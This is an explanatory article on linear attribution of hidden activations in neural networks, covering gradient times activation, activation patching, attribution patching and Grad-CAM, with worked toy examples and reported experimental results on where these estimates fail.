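# Linear attribution of hidden activations to outputs, and where it breaks

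## What does it mean to credit a hidden activation for an output?

Linear attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to one of the network's outputs. In a linear formula, each term's contribution is easy to see, so these methods treat the network as a linear function of its intermediate values near a given input. Because real networks are not linear, the estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Researchers check them by changing an intermediate value, rerunning the network and seeing how the output changes. Most people who use these methods work in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their answers. The estimates mainly help them decide which parts of a very large network to study first.

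### Activations, components and targets

A network is, to a first approximation, a chain of layers. The input $x$ (the pixels of an image, say, or the tokens of a text, meaning its words and word fragments) goes into the first layer, which turns it into a list of numbers $h_1$. The second layer turns $h_1$ into $h_2$, and so on to the end:

$$x \to h_1 \to h_2 \to \dots \to h_L \to \text{output}$$

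A network's hidden layers are those between its input and its output. An *activation* is the number, or vector of numbers, that a hidden part of the network produces on a given input. The weights are fixed after training, but activations vary with the input, so any claim about what an activation contributed applies to one input or to an average over several.

A *component* is any hidden part that a researcher might score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes each layer's activations in an image model as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A channel is one detector that the layer applies everywhere in the image. A component can then be a single cell of the cube (one neuron at one place), a column through it (everything the layer detects at one place) or a slice across it (one detector at all places).

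In a transformer, the architecture language models use, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are banks of neurons that process each token separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes every head and block as reading from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adding its own output back in. The chain of layers is therefore only an approximation, because a late layer can directly read what an early one wrote.

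The *target* is the single number that the attribution is supposed to explain. A network has many outputs (an image classifier may have a thousand classes), so the analyst has to choose one, usually a *logit*, the raw score for a class or token before the network converts its scores into probabilities. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images to match a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they preferred logits because an image can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

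With language models, the target is often a difference between two logits. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its target was the logit of the right answer, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, although the right name's probability averaged only 49 percent. The difference leaves out anything that raises both logits equally, such as the computation that establishes that a name should come next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference because using probability as the target can overlook components that push against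 the right answer.

The *gradient* of the target with respect to an activation is the rate at which the target changes as that activation increases slightly and the others at its layer stay fixed. A *baseline* is the reference value against which we measure an activation's contribution. The contribution is undefined until we choose one. Zero is the usual baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list alternatives for inputs, including the average over the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. The same options exist for hidden activations. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this kind.

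### Why look inside at all?

The first attribution methods scored pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that pixels are a poor unit for explanation because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, its value changes with brightness and contrast, and it is far removed from a concept like "labrador retriever". Hidden units are often closer to the concepts people use. For example, GoogLeNet, the image classifier in that article, has channels that respond to floppy ears. With attribution to hidden layers, we can ask whether a floppy ear at a particular position contributed to the labrador logit, which is a better question than whether the colour of a single pixel did.

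The names given to channels are imprecise, though. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" omits these differences. A high score applies only to the channel, so the claim that the network "used the ear" also depends on the label being right.

The labelling problem is worse in language models, because a single neuron often helps represent many unrelated things. A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early example of this approach. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the features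 as $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Each feature then counts as a component, so there may be millions of components.

### Removing and replacing

Suppose the target depends on two activations through the formula

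$$F = 3a - 2b,$$

and on some input $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so that $F = 4$. Set $a$ to zero and $F$ becomes $-2$, a fall of 6. Set $b$ to zero instead and $F$ becomes 6, a rise of 2. So $a$ contributed $+6$ and $b$ contributed $-2$, and the two contributions add up to the 4 that needed explaining. The gradients here are 3 and $-2$, and multiplying each gradient by its activation gives the same two contributions without removing anything. For a linear function that always works.

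*Ablation* means setting a component to zero, or to its average, and measuring the change in the target. Zero is the simplest replacement but not especially meaningful. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the network may rely on an activation's average value as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice, so they used averages instead. If a head always outputs some name, the average keeps the information that there is a name but removes which name it is. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always occurs twice in their task sentences, and an average over those would have preserved the repetition, which the model needs for the task.

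*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on a *counterfactual input* that differs in one controlled respect, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The next step is to run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, and let the rest of the network carry on from there. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that component carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for every other component. Writing $T$ for the target, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the counterfactual one, the measured effect of a component $n$ is

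$$I(n) = T\big(x \text{ with } n \text{ set to } n(x')\big) - T(x).$$

These are the measurements against which people judge attribution scores, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls activation patching the gold standard. But each measurement tests only one counterfactual, as the toy formula shows. If the counterfactual input gives $a = 1$, patching $a$ lowers $F$ by 3, whereas ablating it lowered $F$ by 6. If the counterfactual input gives $a = 2$, the same value as the original input, patching $a$ doesn't change $F$. These results are consistent because each replaces $a$ with a different value.

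The effect of changing an activation also depends on what stays fixed. Suppose the network computes $b$ from $a$, as $b = a/2$. If we set $a$ to zero and hold $b$ at 1, $F$ falls by 6 as before. If we let the network recompute $b$, then $b$ also becomes zero, and $F$ falls by only 4, to 0. Ordinary patching measures the second effect, because everything downstream of the patch reruns. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the first, by passing the replacement along chosen routes through the network and leaving the other routes unchanged.

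In real models, the credit a component gets depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual input. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation lets patching locate the components that track the language of the text. Replacing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" lets it locate those that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A component that registers only that the sentence is about a location scores zero under the Louvre patch, however much the output depends on it.

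Zhang and Nanda measured how much patching results depend on the way the counterfactual input is made. Earlier work on factual recall had added random noise to the subject of the sentence and found that the effects concentrate in early-to-middle MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak near layer 16 when they added noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped the subject for another landmark. The peak on this task was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, the effects were more concentrated when they swapped tokens. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they call their evidence for this tentative.

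A component's apparent importance also depends on whether we damage it in a healthy run or restore it in a damaged one. If a behaviour needs only one of two components (an OR gate), damaging either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. Putting either one's healthy activation into an otherwise damaged run restores the behaviour, so both look important. If the behaviour needs both components (an AND gate), the results are reversed. GPT-2 small has something close to an OR gate: Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that start copying the right name only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the damaged component appeared to have less than a third of its real effect.

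*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one site at a time cannot in general determine what a mechanism is. For a class of cubic hypotheses about how sites combine, single-site patching misses 30.0 percent of the dimensions with two sites and 71.4 percent with five when the connections between sites are affine (linear plus a constant). An attribution method that reproduced patching perfectly would have the same limitations.

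### The price of doing it directly

Given such complications one might still prefer to measure everything and skip the estimates. The obstacle is that each component needs its own rerun of the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the figure that people usually quote: Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The arithmetic is easy to check against *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which describes the model. It has 80 layers, each with a feed-forward width of $4 \times 8{,}192 = 32{,}768$ neurons, and

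$$80 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}024 \approx 2.7 \times 10^9.$$

At a thousand reruns a second, a full sweep for one pair of prompts would take a month. Averaging over many pairs would multiply that time by the number of pairs.

The problem is much milder for coarse components. The small models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and rerunning a small model a thousand times is practical without a shortcut. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, even without counting each token position separately. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda worked out an intermediate case: every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Patching takes 120,000 reruns, while a gradient-based estimate of all the effects together takes about as much compute as four reruns, a speed-up of roughly 30,000 times.

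Researchers want scores for every component because they are usually looking for a *circuit*, a small subset of components and their connections that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. One measure is the percentage of the original logit difference that survives. Faithfulness depends on the ablation method, just as a single component's score does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and showed that seemingly minor changes of procedure can shift the scores considerably.

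### From pixels to language models

Researchers used gradients for attribution well before they began patching language models. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where the weight on a pixel shows how much the pixel matters. They then approximated a deep network by a linear function near the given image, which takes one backward pass, and mapped the size of the gradient at each pixel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied the idea to hidden layers, scoring a neuron by its activation times its gradient. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) did the same for activations averaged over a million images, and noted that the logits are already linear in the last hidden layer of its network, so only earlier layers need the approximation. From 2023 the work shifted to language models, with Nanda's attribution patching, which uses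 gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. The same year, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* used such estimates to find circuits automatically, by scoring every connection in the model and keeping the few with the highest scores.

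## What do the gradient and gradient times activation measure?

The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the target would change if an activation rose slightly. Gradient times activation estimates a contribution, meaning how much of the target is due to the value the activation has now. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a forecast of an investor's capital in ten years,

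$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, \$105,000 of the \$115,000 forecast comes from the first. Gradient times activation therefore ranks the investments in the opposite order from the gradient. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a dollar and not how much the dollars already invested contribute to the forecast.

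Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps, known as saliency maps, measure sensitivity. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the class score most. They took absolute values, and for colour images kept only the largest of a pixel's three values, so their maps don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got 46.4 percent error with a network that hadn't been trained to locate objects. The winner's network had been, and got 29.9 percent. Large gradients therefore do tend to fall on the object, but this doesn't tell us how much of the score the object accounts for. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) notes that sensitivity analysis explains what would make an image "more/less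 a car", but not what makes it a car.

A further reason not to rank hidden neurons by gradient alone is that their scale is partly an accident of training, whereas pixels share a common scale. Suppose $F = 3a$ and $a = 2$. If we multiply the neuron's output by ten and divide the weight applied to it by ten, the network still computes the same function, but the gradient drops from 3 to 0.3. Gradient times activation is 6 in both versions.

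### The derivation

Let $F(a)$ be the target as a function of one activation, with the others at its layer fixed at their present values and everything downstream recomputed. A first-order Taylor expansion around the present value $a$, evaluated at zero, gives

$$F(0) = F(a) - a\,F'(a) + \tfrac{a^2}{2}F''(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is some number between 0 and $a$. Rearranging,

$$F(a) - F(0) = a\,F'(a) - \tfrac{a^2}{2}F''(\xi).$$

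The left side is the effect of ablating the activation to zero. The first term on the right is gradient times activation, and the last term is its error. If the target is linear in $a$, the error is zero and the estimate equals the ablation effect. The target only has to be linear in that one activation while the others stay fixed, which is a much weaker condition than linearity of the whole network.

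Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the same estimate for a practical purpose. They wanted to know which channels of an image classifier they could delete to make it faster, so their target was the training loss. They dropped the error term, partly because it is expensive to compute and partly because most units in such networks are *ReLUs*, which output $\max(0, z)$ and should keep second derivatives small. The second reason is weaker than it looks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is indeed zero almost everywhere, but its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and there may be many such jumps between $a$ and zero. Ancona and colleagues give an exact expression that covers this case too:

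$$F(a) - F(0) = a \times \big(\text{average of } F' \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } a\big).$$

Gradient times activation replaces that average slope with the slope at one end.

To test how well the estimates match real removals, Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 channels of VGG-16, a classifier they had retrained on bird species, and ranked the channels by the absolute change in loss. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the estimates and the real removals averaged 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Over five combinations of network and dataset, this average ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. The lowest figure came from AlexNet on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where ranking channels by the size of their weights did about as well (0.57). Across layers, the correlation for the bird classifier was only 0.14 with raw scores, but it rose to 0.73 after they rescaled the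 scores within each layer. These rankings average over many images, so the scores for any single image could be less accurate.

Pruning researchers still use the argument. *DADP* (2026), for example, applies it to single connections. The argument has also returned to interpretability research, where *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the derivation for a masked activation to search for circuits in image models.

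### Attribution in GoogLeNet

Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues applied this estimate to GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as did Shan Carter and colleagues in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. If $h_{x,y}$ is the vector of all channel activations at position $(x, y)$ of a layer, its score for class $c$ is the dot product

$$h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} \text{logit}_c .$$

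A position's score is the sum of activation times gradient over the channels at that position. To score a channel, we sum the same products over positions instead. The target can also be a channel in a later layer, so Olah and colleagues could trace a class back to a floppy-ear detector, and that detector back to simpler ones.

GoogLeNet uses *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The true gradient goes entirely to that activation, which produced noise and checkerboard patterns in the maps of positions. For these maps, Olah and colleagues therefore altered the gradient, sharing it among all the activations in the neighbourhood in proportion to their size, and separately cancelled out the checkerboards. Montavon and colleagues recommend a similar proportional rule for pooling, so that explanations vary continuously with the input.

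In a neighbourhood with two activations, 10 and 9, the true gradient gives scores of 10 and 0, while the relaxed gradient gives about 5.3 and 4.3. Removing the larger activation lowers the output by only 1, because the other takes over, and removing the smaller one changes nothing. The relaxed scores arguably show better where the feature is, since it is present at both places. But the Taylor derivation no longer applies to them, and we can't read them as estimates of the effect of ablation.

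This problem doesn't arise at the last hidden layer, mixed5b, because the logits are linear in its activations. Ablating any part of the layer lowers the logit by exactly that part's score. To build an atlas of a layer, Carter and colleagues took one random position from each of their million images, grouped similar activation vectors into cells, and labelled each cell with the class that its members supported most on average. At the middle layer mixed4d, separate cells for windows, cranes and water supported the class "fireboat", though the windows cell supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

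In early layers the labels were unreliable. Carter and colleagues report that the average scores there are very small and the top classes "fairly arbitrary", and that even at mixed4c, in the middle of the network, some labels are "somewhat chaotic". They explain that a texture has no consistent effect on the output without its context. An activation with a small average score may therefore still be important, because it may push the output strongly towards a class in one image and away from it in another.

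They also tested some hypotheses from the atlas. When they compared two similar classes, they found features that seemed to set them apart, and a few looked out of place. For example, the detector that separated "great white shark" from "grey whale" also responded to the red stitching on baseballs. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the top class to great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the top class changed to the intended one about 2 in 5 times. This is evidence that the scores can help people find true facts about a model. But people chose the patches by looking at the atlas, and Carter and colleagues say that some of the features people could have picked have no effect, so the success rate for these hand-picked patches doesn't measure how accurate a typical score is.

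### Scores that add up and are still wrong

In some networks the scores in a layer add up exactly to the output. Montavon and colleagues show this for the inputs of a ReLU network without biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum), and the argument works from any hidden layer onwards. In such a network, multiplying every activation in a layer by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t$:

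$$f(t h) = t f(h).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $t$ and then set $t = 1$:

$$\sum_i h_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = f(h).$$

The left side of the equation is the sum of the scores. With a zero baseline, the equation expresses *completeness*, the property that the scores add up to the change in the target between the baseline and the input.

It is tempting to take a correct sum as a sign that the individual scores are correct. But as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out, there are as many unknown scores as there are features and only one output for them to match, so infinitely many sets of scores have the right sum. A few small functions show how scores, sums and ablations come apart:

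| Function | Activations | Output | Gradient times activation | Fall in output when each is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3a - 2b$ | $a=2,\ b=1$ | 4 | $6,\ -2$ | $6,\ -2$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $a=2,\ b=1$ | 1 | $2,\ -1$ | $1,\ -1$ |
| $ab$ | $a=2,\ b=3$ | 6 | $6,\ 6$ | $6,\ 6$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(a-1)$ | $a=3$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ the scores add up to the output, as the theorem requires, but the score for $a$ is twice its ablation effect. The output falls from 1 to 0 as $a$ falls from 2 to 1, then stays at 0 as $a$ falls from 1 to 0. The average slope is therefore one half, while the slope at the starting point is 1. The ablation effects are correct by definition, but they add up to 0, while the output is 1.

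The product $ab$ has the opposite problem. It is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so each score equals its ablation effect. But each score is also equal to the full output, 6, so the scores sum to 12. For a product of $k$ factors, the sum is $k$ times too large, since scaling every factor by $t$ scales the product by $t^k$. Such products are common in language models, where an attention head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that is also computed from the model's activations.

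Biases can also keep the scores from adding up to the output. For $\text{ReLU}(a-1)$ at $a = 3$, the gradient is 1, so the score is 3, but the output is 2. The difference is the bias of $-1$, which isn't attributed to any activation. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) uses a bias of $-1$ to correct an earlier claim that zero is always a suitable reference point when biases are negative or zero. The output and gradient are both zero at that point, so it lies on a different linear piece of the function from any input that activates the unit.

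Ancona and colleagues show that, in general, no score can match every ablation and also have the right sum. A method satisfies their property *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed together. Ablating one feature at a time satisfies it for $n = 1$ by construction, and completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. They proved that five methods, including gradient times input, single-feature ablation and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline), satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model is linear. The reason they give, that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to record how features interact, also applies to other methods.

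If the model is linear, all five methods agree. Write the output as $\sum_i a_i x_i$ plus a constant. The gradient is $a_i$ everywhere, so multiplying it by the input gives $a_i x_i$, and averaging it along a path first makes no difference. Removing feature $i$ also subtracts exactly $a_i x_i$ from the output. The remaining two methods, which pass credit backwards layer by layer, reduce to the ordinary gradient when there are no nonlinear units. The proof concerns inputs, but we can treat any hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network, so attribution to that layer is unambiguous when the rest of the network is linear.

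Ancona and colleagues found one network that came close, a shallow classifier of film reviews. All the methods agreed on this network, and the sums of their attributions predicted the effect of removing nearly any number of words, apparently because each word affected the output independently of its context. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

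### Does the path matter?

We can also describe these disagreements by saying that credit depends on the order of removal. In the product $ab$, whichever factor we remove first accounts for the whole loss of 6, and removing the other changes nothing. With $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, removing $b$ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and removing $a$ then lowers it to 0. These steps give exactly the gradient scores of $-1$ for $b$ and 2 for $a$, so the score for $a$ matches the effect of removing it after $b$, not the effect of removing it from the intact network.

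Olah and colleagues knew of this problem, which they call path-dependence, but believed it did not dominate their results. They gave two reasons. First, they say the mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so attribution there is well-founded. Second, for layers further apart, they report that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input. They published no measurements for either point.

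The argument about adjacent layers holds for the weighted sum a neuron computes, but not for its output after the ReLU. If $a$ and $b$ are two neurons and $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ is a neuron in the next layer, the score of $a$ can be wrong by a factor of two after a single step. Also, a named layer of GoogLeNet such as mixed4d is a block of several smaller parts, so two "adjacent" layers in the articles are further apart than the word suggests. Consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't establish accuracy, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

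In Molchanov and colleagues' bird classifier, the linear estimate's correlation with real ablation was 0.95 in the first of thirteen layers, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last. If linear approximation became more reliable nearer the output, the correlation should rise through the network. This is only indirect evidence, because the network and the target are different, so it doesn't refute the belief about GoogLeNet. But it is a reason to measure before relying on that belief.

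### Choices that change the scores

Even on a linear function, where the methods agree, the scores depend on decisions that the analyst makes beforehand.

One is whether to explain a logit or a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the gradients are related. If $z_i$ are the logits and $y_i$ the probabilities, then for any activation $x$

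$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \Big( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \Big).$$

An activation that raises every logit equally has no effect on any probability, so the formula gives it a gradient of zero, but its gradient on the logit of class $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the general objection that adding any function $g$ to all the logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but can make its logit gradients almost anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such an alteration, which makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. This changes heatmaps computed from the logits but not those computed from the probabilities. People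 don't deliberately train networks this way, but the example shows that a logit score can reflect something that has no bearing on the model's choice between classes.

Probabilities have a drawback of their own, which is that their gradients shrink as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c (1 - y_c) \frac{\partial (z_c - z_d)}{\partial x}.$$

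The factor in front is 0.25 when the classes are tied and about 0.01 when the model gives one class a probability of 99 percent, so the same change in the logits gets a score about 25 times smaller in the second case. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but advise using logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The difference between two logits, the usual target in language models, avoids both problems because the added function $g$ cancels and the shrinking factor is absent.

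Gradient times activation also depends on where a neuron's zero point is, because it implicitly compares the activation with zero. With another baseline $a_0$, the score would be $(a - a_0)F'(a)$. Suppose again that $F = 3a$ and $a = 2$. If we rewrite the network so that the neuron outputs $a + 5$ and the next layer subtracts the 5, the network behaves the same, but the score rises from 6 to 21. So shifting a neuron can change the product, even though rescaling it, as we saw, does not. For a ReLU neuron, zero at least has a natural meaning, which is that the neuron is off. Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and note that a value of zero may be ordinary data rather than a sign that something is missing.

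With a zero baseline, an inactive neuron scores zero whatever its gradient. If $F = 5 - 4b$ and $b = 0$, the output is high partly because $b$ is inactive, but gradient times activation gives $b$ a score of zero. Patching in $b = 1$ from a counterfactual input would lower the output by 4.

Finally, the scores depend on the axes we use to split the activation vector into components. The dot product of activation and gradient is the same in any orthogonal set of axes, but its individual terms are not. For example, the activation vector $(2, 1)$ and the gradient $(3, -2)$ give scores of 6 and $-2$, which total 4. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one component is the sum of the two old ones and the other is their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the scores become 1.5 and 2.5. The total is still 4, but neither score is negative.

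One reason to keep the original axes for neurons with ReLUs is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But Olah and colleagues found hundreds of channels too many for a person to take in, so they combined them into a handful of groups, computed separately for each image. A group's score is the dot product of its part of the activations with the gradient. They could choose the groups to describe the activations well, or the gradients, or the scores themselves, and each choice could yield a different list of what contributed. Scores from sparse autoencoders likewise depend on how the autoencoder defines its features.

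## What does Grad-CAM gain and lose by averaging gradients?

Grad-CAM produces heat maps that indicate which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents the method for convolutional networks, image models whose layers consist of channels. Like gradient times activation, the method scores the positions of a hidden layer, but it first averages each channel's gradient over all positions. The paper recommends using the last convolutional layer, because its channels tend to respond to object parts and it still retains their locations.

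### From gradients to a heat map

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, let $Z$ be the number of positions, and let $y^c$ be the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradient:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the channels at each position, using those weights:

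$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

A ReLU sets the negative values to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max(0, M^c_{ij}).$$

For the classifier VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 by 14 values, while the image has 224 by 224 pixels. The last step enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation. A pixel that lies a fraction $u$ of the way down and $v$ of the way across between four neighbouring grid points gets the value

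$$(1-u)(1-v)L_{i,j} + u(1-v)L_{i+1,j} + (1-u)v\,L_{i,j+1} + uv\,L_{i+1,j+1}.$$

For display, most software also rescales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

### When averaging costs nothing

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for one kind of network. In these networks, *global average pooling* replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its average over positions, and one linear layer turns the averages into logits. Leaving out the bias, we can write the logit in two ways:

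$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form has one term for each position, and these terms are the class activation map multiplied by the constant $1/Z$. The gradient of channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is therefore identical to gradient times activation and matches ablation exactly, as we saw at GoogLeNet's last hidden layer.

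Many networks did not have this structure, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove their final layers and retrain them. This lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases, but it let the researchers locate objects without training on bounding boxes. Their lowest localization error on the ImageNet test set was 37.1 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps and 34.2 percent for AlexNet trained with boxes. Grad-CAM needs no retraining. On an unmodified VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues got 46.4 percent error on the validation set, close to the 45.1 percent that Class Activation Mapping got on its retrained version.

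### What the average discards

VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position, so a channel's gradient can vary across the image. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient and $\bar g^k$ for its average. Gradient times activation gives a position the score $\sum_k g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, whereas Grad-CAM gives it $\sum_k \bar g^k A^k_{ij}$. The difference is

$$\sum_k \big(g^k_{ij}-\bar g^k\big)A^k_{ij},$$

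which is large where a channel is active and its gradient is far from its average.

Take a layer with one channel and two positions, and let the target be $F = 5 + a_1 - a_2$ with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. The gradients are 1 and $-1$, so Grad-CAM's weight is 0 and the map is blank. But removing the first activation lowers $F$ by 1 and removing the second raises it by 1, exactly as the position scores of 1 and $-1$ predict. A real classifier might behave like this if a blue texture counted towards a class at the top of the image and against it at the bottom. With the same activations, other gradients lead to other errors:

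| Gradients | Gradient times activation | Grad-CAM's weight | Grad-CAM's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,\ -1$ | $1,\ -1$ | 0 | $0,\ 0$ |
| $1,\ 0$ | $1,\ 0$ | 0.5 | $0.5,\ 0.5$ |
| $3,\ -1$ | $3,\ -1$ | 1 | $1,\ 1$ |

In the second row, Grad-CAM highlights a position that has no effect on the target. In the third row, it shows evidence against the class as evidence for the class.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position and sums over channels. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, these products are the terms the layer adds up to get the logit, so the scores are exact. They offer no guarantee for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

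One comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection and two networks that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. For each of 250 pairs of maps, five online workers compared the two maps; they weren't told which method had made which. For dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger 71 percent of the time and HiResCAM's 14 percent of the time. For potted plants, they judged Grad-CAM's to be larger 22 percent of the time and HiResCAM's 68 percent. In most classes, the workers also thought Grad-CAM's map was more focused on the object. On one of the networks, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines (31.8 percent against 29.1).

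The less accurate map therefore looked better. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct, because a model may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM makes it seem that a model detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

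### A network with a known blind spot

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the problem on a network that cannot use part of its input. In a VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last convolutional layer to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the image, therefore cannot affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five for 87.0 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4 percent for a version without this change.

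They then made 200 test images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the blind spot. They made half of the images by combining photographs and the other half with an image generator. They scored each map by its size inside the blind spot as a percentage of its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49.

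| Method | Pasted images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
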